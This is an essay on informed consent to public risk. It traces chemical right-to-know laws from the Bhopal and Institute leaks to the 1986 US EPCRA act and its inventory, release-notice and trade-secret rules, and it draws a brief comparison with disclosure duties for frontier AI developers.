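# Chemical right-to-know laws after Bhopal and informed public consent to frontier AI risk

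## What informed consent means when the risk is public

A right-to-know law gives workers, residents or the public a legal right to information about a hazard that a company or government controls. The United States and the European Community passed such laws for chemical plants in the 1980s. The American law came in 1986, less than two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of nearby residents. More recently, the European Union and several American states have required developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the time, to disclose information. Both groups of laws bear on whether people can consent to a danger when its makers keep the facts about it private.

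Consent changes what one party may do to another. MacLean (2012), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, treats informed consent as a basic part of moral justification that distinguishes employment from servitude and surgery from assault with a deadly weapon. His examples are dealings between individuals, but a factory that could poison a district, or an AI system that could help strangers attack a hospital's computers, endangers people who have never dealt with its owner.

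### The medical model

The most developed account of informed consent comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the doctrine became dominant in clinical practice during the twentieth century, replacing an older ethos of trust in the doctor's judgement. The Nuremberg Code responded to the cruelty of Nazi experiments by making voluntary consent essential in research on human subjects.

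In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp report wide agreement that informed consent has five elements. The first is disclosure, in which the doctor tells the patient what the treatment is for, what it may do to him and what else he could try. The patient must understand what he has heard and decide voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation. He must also be competent to make this particular decision, since someone who can weigh up a simple procedure may be unable to weigh up a complicated one. Finally, he must consent.

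Faden and Beauchamp think the usual wording of that last element is too weak. A patient can go along with a treatment plan as a schoolchild goes along with a punishment, without giving anyone permission. They require authorisation, in which the patient uses his own authority to give the doctor a right to proceed and takes some responsibility for the result. On their definition, a person gives informed consent by intentionally authorising a professional, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control.

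They distinguish this from a second sense, in which any consent counts as informed if it satisfies the institution's rules. Consent can meet either definition without meeting the other. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old gives a kidney to her twin after long thought. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect because her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one. A North Carolina statute, on the other hand, treated a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, whether or not the signer did. The legal scholar Jay Katz complained that American courts had in effect reduced informed consent to a duty to warn. The same complaint applies to right-to-know laws, since a company can file every form the law requires without anyone near the plant deciding whether to accept the risk.

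### A patient and a town

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) describes a physician who proposes to remove a man's prostate without mentioning that the operation will make him sterile. The man does not want to become sterile, but he signs the form. The physician cannot treat the signature as permission, because he obtained it by withholding this fact. He can fix this by telling the man, checking that he understands, and accepting his answer. If the man says no, the physician does not operate, and the refusal has little effect on other people.

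Now suppose that a company wants to store forty tonnes of a toxic gas on the edge of a town of ten thousand people.

Disclosure works almost the same way when consent must come from a town instead of one person. The company can tell ten thousand people the truth as easily as one, though it will have to publish the facts and keep them available for new residents. The requirement of understanding has to be weaker, because nobody can check that every household follows the toxicology. But the town can have enough people who do follow it (the fire chief, some doctors, a reporter, whoever leads the opposition) and can explain it to the rest.

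Voluntary consent is even harder to secure. A patient can refuse a treatment by leaving the clinic, but a resident who objects to a chemical plant has to sell her home and move, which poorer residents are less able to afford. Shrader-Frechette (1993), in *Burying Uncertainty*, describes the same pattern in the workplace. People with more education and income are less willing to take risky jobs or to tolerate a hazardous facility nearby. So although economists argue that workers accept danger in return for higher wages, the people best placed to give genuine consent tend to refuse, and those who seem to have consented often had little choice. Residents' silence about a chemical plant is therefore poor evidence that they agreed to it.

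When a risk is public, the requirement that a person be competent to consent becomes a question of whose consent is needed. Children who live in the town cannot decide, and commuters who spend their days there have no vote. It is also unclear how far downwind a person must live before the company may leave her out of the decision.

Authorisation as medicine practises it cannot work for a public risk. If one resident's refusal is binding, she decides for the other 9,999, and if it isn't, she lives beside a gas tank that she turned down. A patient's refusal can be final because the risk of the operation falls on him. Van de Poel (2015) makes the same distinction in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, describing the risks of nanoparticles in sunscreen as falling largely on individuals and an explosion in a chemical plant as a collective risk. For a collective risk,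 authorisation has to come from a council, a vote or a licensing agency instead of from each person. The result is better called public consent, an agreement to a shared risk that people give through representatives, hearings or ballots.

### Whether consent carries over

Faden and Beauchamp accept that political theorists ground the authority of governments in consent, but they confine "informed consent" to medicine and research, where the term has its history. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger applied the term more widely in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, whose first edition appeared in 1983. They described engineering as a form of social experimentation, in which the people who live with a new technology are experimental subjects and its makers need their informed consent. Van de Poel quotes the two conditions they proposed for cases in which the individuals cannot be readily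 identified. The information that a rational person would need must have been widely distributed in understandable form, and a group that represents people of similar interests, concerns and exposure must have consented as their proxy.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work van de Poel draws on, denies that the medical model transfers to groups. Applied literally, it gives every affected person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. Van de Poel thinks the proxy condition does not solve this problem. Requiring the representative group to be unanimous may still be too strict, and he doubts that a majority decision would count as informed consent at all.

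A patient usually responds to a proposal that somebody else has drafted, and Faden and Beauchamp hold that the proposal's origin makes no difference to the patient's consent. A town may care a good deal about the origin. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) attributes this to the fact that most people accept the aim of medicine but dispute the aims of particular technologies. Opponents of third-generation mobile phone masts, for instance, argued that the existing masts handled messages perfectly well and that the new ones served only luxury. Asveld concludes that consent to technology calls for a more extensive procedure than a hospital's, one that covers the choices made before the technology arrives and gives each individual less power to decide the outcome.

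Van de Poel drops informed consent as the test but keeps the principle behind it, respect for autonomy. Four of his sixteen conditions for introducing an experimental technology apply that principle. They require that the people exposed be informed, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, that the people exposed can influence how it starts, runs and stops, and that they can withdraw from it. He adds protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm, because a majority might otherwise sacrifice a minority. Withdrawal is the hardest of these to provide. People in the town would have to move house, and people exposed to a technology in general use may have no practicable way to withdraw.

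In *Risk and Consent* (1982), MacLean argued that decisions imposing risks from the centre need a justification and that consent is the most promising one, since appeals to justice, rights or efficiency would do little to settle how safe is safe enough. Because nobody can obtain actual consent from very large numbers of people, he turned to other kinds, including what a reasonable person would agree to. He conceded that the models with more power to justify a decision are also more controversial. One ground for controversy is that, if hypothetical consent is enough, an agency could work out what a reasonable resident would accept without telling any real resident anything, and a company would need to inform only the regulator.

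Shrader-Frechette gives reasons to reject that conclusion. She examines the plan to bury nuclear waste permanently under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. She allows that representatives may sometimes consent for others, but only if an authentic and informed majority makes the decision and the burdens of such decisions fall fairly evenly across social groups. She judges that the plan failed both conditions. About 80 per cent of Nevadans opposed the repository, and its greatest risks fell on people not yet born. Residents of four states with candidate sites had accused the Department of Energy of withholding data, and the department refused to fund Nevada's requests for independent experts until the state's attorney general sued. She concludes that people who cannot get adequate information about a risk cannot exercise their right to consent to it. Her argument is strongest against secrecy. Her claim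 about future generations depends on the reasonable guess that they would feel as Nevadans did.

One way to avoid giving each individual a veto is to seek consent from the community as a whole. Under a nuclear waste proposal in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, each community would decide whether to accept new infrastructure and negotiate benefits that leave it better off, provided that the compensation is not coercive. This only partly answers Hansson's objection, because a resident who voted no would still live beside the site if the community accepted it.

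### Disclosure as a precondition

These writers disagree much more about whether a town can consent to a risk than about whether it ought to know of it. Even van de Poel, who abandons the medical test, still requires someone to inform the people exposed. That agreement rests on what may be called the precondition claim, that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient for valid consent. Consent is valid, in Dougherty's usage, when it releases someone from a duty, as a patient's agreement releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut.

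The claim that informed consent always requires disclosure is too strong. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician who undergoes a procedure may know all about it without any disclosure, and on their view consent requires understanding, whatever its source. Dougherty describes two rival views. Some philosophers treat consent as a communication between two parties, which fails unless one discloses and the other understands. Others require only that the doctor take reasonable steps to disclose and that the patient understand the basics of what he is agreeing to.

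Dougherty's own position fits public risk better than any of these. He adapts a case from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon in which officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian is hurt taking a short cut through the site. The officials cannot shift responsibility to the pedestrian just because he chose to walk there. It also matters whether they had a good reason to dig, took reasonable steps to limit the danger, and publicised the risks. On his view, consent works the same way. Someone who fails to give another person information they are owed cannot rely on consent that results from that failure. If the information would not have changed the decision, failing to supply it is still wrong, but this reason for calling the consent invalid no longer applies.

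With that correction, the claim covers cases where the party creating a risk holds material facts about it that the people exposed cannot learn by other means. Public risk from private industry is very often like this. Even a town full of chemists, who could work out what a given gas would do to them, could not work out how much of it the local plant stores.

The second half of the claim follows from the other elements of informed consent. Residents may receive a document they cannot understand. They may understand it but have no say in the licence, or have a say but be unable to afford to leave if the vote goes against them.

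The claim also does not by itself establish that disclosure must be compulsory. A company that voluntarily published every material fact would satisfy it without any statute. The argument for a law also depends on the premise that companies will not reliably publish facts that count against them, or that outsiders cannot tell whether they have done so. That premise is empirical, and four decades of chemical regulation provide evidence on it.

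### Three kinds of fact

A disclosure law can make a company reveal what it holds, what has gone wrong, and what could happen. The imagined plant would report that a particular tank holds forty tonnes of a named gas. It would report its past leaks, injuries and near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. It would also give an estimate of how far a gas cloud would travel if the tank burst and how many people live within that distance.

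The three kinds of information differ in how easily a company can keep them incomplete. An inspector can check an inventory by counting tanks. A record of accidents depends on somebody having written them down, often a person with reasons not to. An account of what could happen depends on which events the analyst considered, and Shrader-Frechette complained that the Yucca Mountain assessors generally set aside scenarios they rated below one chance in ten thousand. Requiring companies to publish hazards therefore achieves little unless they must also study them. All three kinds also concern only danger, whereas a doctor must explain the purpose of a treatment, its benefits and the alternatives, which is much of what the opponents of the phone masts wanted to argue about.

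The same division applies to frontier AI. A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program that acquires its abilities by training on enormous quantities of text, images and computer code. Several laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations. Engineers do not program the model's abilities individually, and they discover many of them only by testing the finished model. The developer therefore has the test results, the versions without safety restrictions, the log of failures, and experience of using the model internally before release. Outsiders can question the public version once it is released. For AI, the division is between the capabilities the company holds, the incidents that have already happened, and an estimate of the harm those capabilities might do in the wrong hands or out of control.

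A disclosure duty may achieve less for AI than for chemicals, because a company cannot disclose what nobody has found out. A chemical company knows how much gas it has, and toxicologists elsewhere know what the gas does to lungs. An AI developer may be the only party with good evidence about what its model can do, and that evidence may have large gaps. Van de Poel raises this difficulty against Martin and Schinzinger, arguing that the information a rational person would need about an experimental technology sometimes does not exist.

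## Bhopal 1984 and Institute 1985: what the neighbours had not been told

At Bhopal, much of the information a rational person would have wanted existed. Union Carbide, the plant's American parent company, held some of it in confidential files, and a local journalist had printed part of the rest.

Bhopal, a city in central India, had about a million residents in 1984. Union Carbide India Limited, 50.9 per cent owned by the American company Union Carbide, made a pesticide called Sevin at a factory there. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), the site was zoned for light industry and commerce, and the plant was at first approved only to mix chemicals made elsewhere. Under pressure from competitors, the company began making the ingredients itself, including methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile liquid that gives off a poisonous gas. By 1984 demand had fallen,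 the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, and its managers had orders to prepare it for sale.

### The night of 2 December

At about eleven that night, an operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure in a storage tank. Roughly a ton of water had entered some forty tons of MIC, and the reaction was heating the tank. Around one in the morning, a safety valve gave way and the gas spread over the city while people slept. Most of those who died immediately lived in the slum colony next to the plant. Union Carbide blames sabotage, but Broughton reports that numerous independent sources have challenged that theory.

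The plant had three safety systems for an event of this kind, and none was working. A refrigeration unit was meant to keep the MIC cold so that any reaction would go slowly, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, and a flare tower to burn it. Union Carbide's investigators, quoted in *The Crime of Union Carbide 03* by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a survivors' charity, found that the scrubber had been on standby since 23 October and that the flare was down for maintenance. According to another passage the charity takes from the same report, the refrigeration had been off since June. The MIC was therefore at 15 to 20°C when it should have been near zero. Broughton dates the scrubber's shutdown later, to three weeks before the leak, but also reports that all three systems were out of action.

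The death toll is still disputed. In 1989 Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, based on an estimate of 3,000 deaths. The government later told the Supreme Court that 5,295 people had died, as LiveLaw's *Supreme Court’s Curative Order* records, but in 2023 the court refused to reopen the settlement. Broughton gives 3,800 immediate deaths. A health clinic in Bhopal, cited by India Together, put the immediate toll at 8,000, and Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) gives up to 10,000 deaths within three days and more than 22,000 in all. The figures differ partly because Amnesty's total includes people who died of the effects over the following decades. Researchers also lost track of many people who fled the city and never came back. The later accounts all agree that more than half a million people breathed the gas.

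### Who knew about the danger

Union Carbide knew the most about the plant's dangers. According to Amnesty International, one of the company's confidential reports described MIC as poisonous to humans when inhaled as early as 1974. In May 1982 an American team inspected the Bhopal plant and listed 61 hazards. They rated 30 of them major, and 11 were in the units that handled MIC and phosgene, another poisonous gas. India Together reports that the company marked the audit "business confidential". The count does not show which hazards the managers had fixed by 1984, and neighbours could not ask about them because they did not have the list.

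In a second internal document, inspectors came closer to predicting the accident. In September 1984 Union Carbide's management received a safety survey of the MIC unit at Institute, West Virginia, whose blueprints had been used for the Bhopal factory. According to the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal*, the inspectors warned that cooling water could leak into a storage tank and start a runaway reaction. Less than three months later, water caused the same reaction at Bhopal, though it entered by a different route, apparently from the washing of pipes.

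The state government had some warning too. Broughton writes that local officials were aware of safety problems at the plant and hesitated to impose costs on a struggling company that employed so many people. NDTV reports that the chief minister, Arjun Singh, assured the state assembly that he had inspected the plant himself and that all was well.

Rajkumar Keswani, a journalist who lived a couple of kilometres away, had reached the opposite conclusion. He spent nine months on his first article, with help from two men the factory had fired. According to the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rajkumar Keswani, Journalist Who Predicted Bhopal, Dies of Covid*, he learned that MIC is heavier than air, so a leak would stay near the ground instead of dispersing. He published three warnings in a small Hindi weekly in September and October 1982, the first under a headline that The Leaflet's *Rajkumar Keswani’s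 warning about a gas tragedy in Bhopal* translates as "Save Please, Save This City". A national newspaper picked up the story, and Keswani repeated his warnings over the next two years. Neither the company nor the state acted on them.

Residents who missed these articles had little other information. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Beyond Belief* says that nobody told them or the local authorities about the dangers. The claim about the authorities is hard to reconcile with Broughton's account, but the claim about the residents is easy to believe. A reporter needed nine months and two insiders to find out what the factory stored, so a family in the slum colony could hardly have known.

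The doctors who treated the victims did not know which gas they were dealing with or what it did. According to Scientific American's *Bhopal at 30* (2014), the American embassy in New Delhi was frantically calling Washington for information about MIC on 3 December. Amnesty International accuses Union Carbide of withholding what it knew about the gas's toxicity while people were dying. The company first recommended treatment with sodium thiosulfate, which works against cyanide but not against MIC, and then withdrew the recommendation. Many patients responded well to the drug, and some victims' blood had the cherry-red colour of acute cyanide poisoning. MIC can break down into hydrogen cyanide at the temperature the tank had reached. Union Carbide denied that the cloud contained any and researchers disagreed, so nobody can say how many patients were harmed by withdrawing the advice. When Amnesty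 reported in 2024, the company had still not named the other chemicals that escaped.

### What a warning could have changed

Keswani's escape suggests how much it helped to know about the leak that night. In Outlook India's *Every Breath A Stranglehold*, he says he began to cough soon after going to bed, shut the windows and telephoned the police, who told him that a Union Carbide tank had burst. He told his family to leave with wet handkerchiefs over their noses and sent his parents towards the new city on his brother's scooter. He then forgot his own instructions and rode towards the plant, until the crowd coming the other way made him turn back. The whole family survived, with lasting damage to their health. He says most people in the streets followed one another without knowing where they were going.

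Earlier information could have reduced this part of the harm. People who knew to cover their faces and which way to go would have breathed less gas, and doctors who knew what the gas was would have wasted less time. The Bhopal Medical Appeal, which campaigns for the survivors, claims that simple instructions could have saved thousands of lives. The figure is impossible to check, but the claim does not depend on any unusual medicine or equipment.

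Better information would not have prevented all of the harm. The plant stored forty tons of MIC beside a crowded settlement, and neighbours who learned that the refrigeration was off could not have switched it on. Many could not have afforded to live elsewhere. The city had four major hospitals, too few doctors and beds, and no system for responding to mass casualties, so even well-informed doctors would have had more patients than they could treat.

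Events within two weeks of the leak gave limited evidence of how residents would respond to notice. Singh announced on 12 December that fifteen tonnes of MIC remained in the plant and that the only way to remove it was to restart production and use it up. By the time the operation began on 14 December, Keswani recalls, hundreds of thousands of people had left for their villages or other cities. They had a date, a known danger and somewhere to go for a few days. Fresh memories of the dead must have influenced them more than the announcement did, so an ordinary warning in 1983 would probably have led far fewer people to leave.

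Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology policy then at Cornell University, asked whether better information would have prevented the disaster. In *The Bhopal disaster and the right to know*, Jasanoff (1988) first examines who may receive information under disclosure laws, who must disclose it or produce it where it is missing, and what it should contain. She argues that the laws should widen both groups and require more systematic information about risk, including estimates of probability. But she concludes that knowledge means little without the power to act preventively. When a company brings a technology into a country, she argues, the people with a right to know about it must be able to take part in the decision while a different technology can still be chosen.

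The response to Keswani's warnings supports Jasanoff. They were public for two years, but the families in most danger could not make anyone act on them. However, Keswani had only his own reporting to set against the chief minister's assurance, and Singh would probably have found it harder to tell the assembly all was well if members had held the company's own list of 30 major hazards. This makes disclosure more valuable than Jasanoff's conclusion might suggest, but it still works only through people who already have some power, such as legislators, editors and judges.

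In a later case that Broughton reviews, residents were able to intervene before construction. The American company DuPont wanted to build a nylon plant in Goa, on India's west coast, under an investment agreement that freed it from liability for accidents. Residents protested for nearly a decade, largely because the company would have had to clear an ecological site, and DuPont gave up the location. The people living beside the Bhopal plant had no comparable opportunity once the MIC unit was running. In *Bhopal’s Trials of Knowledge and Ignorance*, Jasanoff (2007) finds that even after the leak, officials gave no weight to what the victims knew about themselves.

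### The leak at Institute

Union Carbide shut the MIC unit at Institute after Bhopal. Residents had already begun to ask questions, and a plant spokesman admitted to Time (1984) that a full evacuation by road would cause a massive traffic jam, though he thought the plant's safety features made an evacuation very unlikely. In January 1985 Henry Waxman, a California congressman, published the September safety survey, which warned of a runaway reaction. The company spent about $5 million on the MIC unit and restarted it in May. It also declared that a disaster like Bhopal could not happen there.

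The leak came on Sunday 11 August, from a different unit, and involved a different chemical. Coppock reconstructs the sequence in *Communicating Corporate Disaster*. Workers had pumped a solution of aldicarb oxime, a pesticide ingredient, into an old reactor that they were using as a storage tank. They did not know that steam was flowing through the jacket around it. They later tried to empty the tank and thought they had succeeded, but about 500 gallons remained. The control-room computer would have shown the temperature climbing, but nobody called up the display for a tank they believed to be empty. At 9.24 am the vessel's seals burst, releasing about 3,800 pounds of chemicals. Hospitals treated 134 people and admitted 28, and nobody died.

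The plant had a new $80,000 computer system for predicting where a leak would drift. The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Leak Tied to Storing Gas in Steam Vessel* (1985) reported that the company had programmed it for only three chemicals: MIC, phosgene and chlorine. The shift supervisor entered MIC as a substitute for the chemical that had leaked. The computer predicted that the cloud would stay inside the fence, but it drifted into a residential area and across the river to a shopping centre.

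The plant telephoned the county at 9.35, by Coppock's account. A mistake in its log put the call at 9.44, and the press criticised the company for the longer delay. The first call did not indicate that the public needed to do anything. The siren sounded 36 minutes after operators found the leak, according to Time's *Under a Noxious Cloud of Fear* (1985). Thad Epps, the company's spokesman, defended its caution about raising alarms by comparing a plant that warns too often to the boy who cried wolf. By the end of the week the chairman, Warren Anderson, had reversed that policy, promising to "pull the cord first, then apologize if it wasn't necessary".

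Doctors again received poor information. The plant physician told hospitals that aldicarb oxime was a very minor irritant with no long-term effects, but a year earlier, in a memo to a congressional subcommittee, the company had put it in the most toxic of four classes. Epps replied that the class covered a wide range and that MIC was about ten times as toxic as aldicarb oxime. That may be so, but the hospitals had heard only that the chemical was a minor irritant. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that nearly two weeks after the leak, the company added that a highly poisonous cyanide gas had also escaped.

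Coppock explains why a company in this position tends to say little. Its lawyers advise it to release as little as possible in case of lawsuits, and its engineers want to wait until they are sure of the cause. Only its communications staff want to tell everything quickly. His account supports the premise that companies will not reliably publish facts that count against them, even if no one is being dishonest.

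Institute also lacked residents who could have explained the plant to their neighbours, because most people there were black and the company had not hired black workers until a few years before the leak. Researchers who surveyed the wider valley that autumn found people generally well informed, friendly to the industry that employed many of them, and distrustful of their sources of information. In interviews, residents asked for more say in company and government decisions.

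### The right-to-know movement and Congress

American campaigners had been asking for chemical information well before Bhopal. Montgomery's *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents* (1986) dates the first state right-to-know laws to the late 1970s. These laws protected workers, on the reasoning that people who understood a substance were less likely to fall ill from it. Cincinnati was among the first cities to follow soon after, and in 1981 Philadelphia passed an ordinance that covered residents as well as workers. New Jersey's Worker and Community Right to Know Act of 1983 required employers to report the hazardous substances they used to the state, the county health department, and the police and fire services. Anyone could ask for a copy.

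The federal government followed in 1983 with a narrower rule for manufacturing workers, which required labels and a data sheet for each hazardous chemical. Business groups argued in court that this rule displaced the stricter state and city laws. In 1985 a federal appeals court ruled that it displaced New Jersey's law only as it applied to manufacturing workers, leaving the parts that served residents in force. By 1986 about 23 states had community right-to-know laws. Some came after Bhopal, but Jasanoff says the disaster led activists to renew their demands, which implies that the demands predated it.

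Bhopal brought these demands to national attention, but Americans could still treat it as a foreign accident. Broughton, for example, judges the Indian plant's safety to have been far below Institute's. That comparison became much less reassuring when Institute itself had a leak, after $5 million of improvements and months of assurances. The leak also gave Congress a specific failure to legislate against. Within days, John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to seek stiffer civil and criminal penalties for delays like the one at Institute. Congress was already working on a bill to renew Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, and both chambers added emergency planning and a national right to know to their versions.

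The US Environmental Protection Agency's *More on EPCRA* (2021) traces the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 to the two accidents. The Center for Effective Government's *Lessons of Bhopal* (2009) credits the West Virginia leak in particular with driving Congress to pass it. Neither account mentions that states and cities had already tried out chemical inventories, public access and exemptions for trade secrets.

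Jasanoff's condition remained largely unmet. Montgomery found that no federal agency could order a plant to change its processes to prevent a sudden release, and that New Jersey was the only state that required companies to plan how to prevent one. The new act required companies to report their chemicals and communities to prepare for an accident, but it did not require any plant to operate differently.

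## The US right-to-know act of 1986: inventories, release notices and trade secrets

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) became law on 17 October 1986. Its right-to-know provisions survived heavy opposition from industry and from the Reagan administration's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know* (Wolf, 1996). The agency had itself found in 1985 that more than 6,900 toxic releases in the United States over the previous five years had killed 135 people and injured nearly 1,500.

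The act requires communities to plan for chemical emergencies and companies to supply the information needed for those plans. The public may read most of that information. Section 313 also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a database of factories' yearly pollution.

### Commissions, committees and plans

The U.S. Code's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know* chapter, which codifies the act, gave every governor six months to appoint a state emergency response commission. The commission divided the state into planning districts and appointed a local emergency planning committee for each. A committee must include elected officials, police, firefighters, health and hospital staff, journalists, community groups and the owners of the plants concerned. It must hold public meetings about its emergency plan and respond to public comments. Anyone with an interest may petition the commission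 to change the committee's membership.

Residents of the valley around Institute had asked for more say in company and government decisions, and the committee gave people like them a seat. But the committee cannot refuse a plant, limit how much gas the plant keeps or order a repair. It resembles the representative group that Martin and Schinzinger wanted as a proxy for the people exposed to a technology, except that nobody asks the committee for its consent.

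Each committee had two years to write its plan and must review it every year. The plan identifies the plants that hold dangerous chemicals and the roads used to transport them. It names the people who will take charge in an emergency and explains how officials will warn the public and work out which areas a release will reach. It must also contain evacuation plans with alternative traffic routes, which would have helped in Institute.

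The planning rules cover any plant that holds enough of an "extremely hazardous substance", a chemical on a list that EPA keeps. The original list had 386 entries, according to Wolf. Each chemical has a threshold planning quantity, the amount at which a plant must identify itself to the authorities. The threshold for methyl isocyanate is 500 pounds, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, and the tank at Bhopal held well over a hundred times as much.

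The plant must name an employee to work with the committee and must promptly provide any information the committee requests that is necessary for the plan. This power to request information is the committee's strongest. Wolf writes that the information typically includes safety audits and hazard assessments, the kind of document that Union Carbide had marked confidential at Bhopal. However, the committee has to ask for it, and a member has to know what to ask for. Wolf also states that the public can see everything a plant gives the committee, but the statute's section on public access covers only emergency plans, chemical data sheets, inventory and pollution forms, and written notices that follow a release. It is therefore doubtful that residents have a right to read an audit the committee has obtained.

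### What a water plant must file

Suppose a private company runs a town's water plant and disinfects the water with chlorine, a gas that burns the lungs. It keeps 4,000 pounds in two one-ton containers. The planning quantity for chlorine is 100 pounds, so even one of the 150-pound cylinders that small waterworks use would bring the plant under the act. The deadlines below come from the statute and EPA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022).

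| Event | What the company sends | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine on site first reaches 100 pounds | Notice that the planning rules apply, and the name of the plant's emergency coordinator | State commission and local committee (the coordinator's name goes to the committee) | 60 days |
| Chlorine on site first reaches 100 pounds | A safety data sheet for chlorine, or a list of hazardous chemicals that includes it | State commission, local committee and fire department | 3 months |
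| A change at the plant that may affect the emergency plan | Notice of the change | Local committee | 30 days |
| The end of each calendar year | Inventory of the hazardous chemicals held that year | State commission, local committee and fire department | 1 March |
| 10 pounds of chlorine escape within 24 hours | Notice by telephone, by radio or in person | State commission and the committee's emergency coordinator | Immediately |
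| After that first notice | Written follow-up notice | State commission and local committee | As soon as practicable |

The inventory covers many more chemicals than the planning rules do. It applies to any chemical for which workplace-safety law requires a data sheet, and Wolf puts the number of these at more than 50,000. The eCFR's *Who must comply with the hazardous chemical reporting requirements of this part?* gives the reporting threshold for most of them as 10,000 pounds. For an extremely hazardous substance, the threshold is 500 pounds or the planning quantity, whichever is lower. Chlorine's planning quantity is 100 pounds, so a company must report it from that amount.

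Congress provided two versions of the inventory form. Tier I groups chemicals by type of danger and gives only totals, so a reader could learn that a plant held chemicals harmful to health but not which ones. Tier II lists each chemical, describes how and where the plant stores it, and gives ranges for the largest amount and the average daily amount. The act made Tier I the default and let officials request Tier II, but in practice the states now require Tier II.

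The fire department can also inspect the site and obtain the exact location of each chemical. Companies cannot withhold this information from firefighters, who need it most because they would have to enter the building.

The act exempts government bodies from civil penalties for failing to file an inventory, so a town that owned a plant would not be fined for a missing one. A water utility may also need other companies' inventories, because a chemical tank upstream can contaminate its supply. Congress amended the act in 2018 to require state commissions to tell drinking-water agencies about reportable releases and to give water systems the inventories of nearby plants, according to EPA's *What is EPCRA?*.

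### Notice of a release

Whether a company must report a leak depends on how much escapes. For chlorine the reportable quantity is 10 pounds within 24 hours, a four-hundredth of what the imagined plant holds. The company must therefore call the authorities if 11 pounds drift across the fence and over an empty field, but this part of the act does not require a call if nine pounds drift across and put a neighbour in hospital.

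For most purposes, the quantity released is a better trigger for a notice than an injury. An operator can estimate how much gas has escaped long before anyone knows who is ill. A quantity rule also covers many near misses, which matter because a leak that harms nobody may show that a valve is failing. However, a fixed threshold will sometimes miss a small leak in a dangerous place.

The first notice must give the chemical's name, the estimated amount released, the time and duration of the release, the known health risks, medical advice where appropriate, and precautions such as evacuation. The company need only give the details it knows, and must not delay the emergency response to collect others. It then sends a written account of what it did to contain the release, with updated medical information. These requirements address the main failures at Institute, but they still rely on the company's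 own account of the health risks, which was faulty at Institute.

The duty has a large exemption for releases that expose only people within the company's own site. A leak could put twenty workers in hospital without anyone having to tell the local committee under this section. Neighbours then miss a warning about a leak that might have reached their houses on a windier day.

The exemption also depends on operators judging correctly, in the first minutes of a leak, where the gas will go. Wolf writes that Union Carbide did not notify the authorities at Institute because its officials believed the gas would stay inside the perimeter. Coppock writes that the plant did telephone the county, but both agree that the company underestimated how far the gas would spread. An operator who trusted the same computer forecast today could conclude that he had nothing to report.

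EPA works from lists, so it can also miss a chemical. Its list of extremely hazardous substances includes aldicarb, the finished pesticide, but has no entry under the name aldicarb oxime, the ingredient that leaked at Institute. Releases of substances on a separate Superfund list also require notice, and another chemical in the mixture might have required it.

The section applies only after a chemical has been released, so a similar rule at Bhopal would not have required notice of the disabled safety systems before the night of the disaster. The duty to tell the committee about relevant changes comes closer to requiring such notice, and a plant that had switched off its refrigeration ought to report it. But the company initially decides which changes are relevant, and the managers at Bhopal evidently did not think this one dangerous enough to reverse.

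### What a resident can obtain

Someone who lives beside the water plant can write to the local committee or the state commission and ask for the plant's Tier II form. She must name the plant in her request, and the committee or commission must reply within 45 days. She can also read the emergency plan, the data sheet for chlorine and any written follow-up notices at a designated office during working hours. The committee must announce each year in local newspapers that these documents exist.

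She would learn from the form that the plant stores chlorine, roughly how much, and in what kind of container. She might not learn where on the site it is, because the commission and the committee must withhold the location of any chemical if the owner asks, and the owner does not have to give a reason.

Her right is weaker if the officials don't already have the form. They must obtain it for her if the plant has stored more than 10,000 pounds of the chemical. Below that amount, she has to explain her general need for the information, and they can choose whether to ask the company for it. The 4,000 pounds of chlorine in the example is forty times the planning quantity, but the officials could still decline to request the form. This gap matters less than it did in 1986 because Tier II filing is now routine.

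An American resident can now get, by writing a letter, much of the kind of information about a plant's chemicals that Keswani had to dig out for himself in Bhopal. He also wanted to know whether the plant was safe, but the Tier II form does not record whether the alarms work, how far a toxic cloud would travel or what inspectors have found. A resident can learn what the company holds and, if a leak was large enough and crossed the fence, what went wrong. She can learn what could happen only as far as the local emergency planning committee has worked it out for its plan.

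A resident also has to act first. The company does not have to write to her, and a family that has just moved to the town may never see the newspaper notice.

### Trade secrets

Companies often object to disclosure because competitors will read it too. Section 322 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, deals with this objection in detail. It allows a company to withhold only a chemical's specific identity, meaning its name and anything else that would reveal exactly what it is. The company still reports the quantity, type of container and hazards on the form.

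A company that withholds a chemical's name as a trade secret must give a generic class instead. EPA's rules in the eCFR's *Trade Secrecy Claims* advise choosing a class that describes the chemical's structure, so a plant might report an "isocyanate" without saying which one. The state and local bodies receive this public version, while EPA receives the full version with the name and the company's written reasons for keeping it secret.

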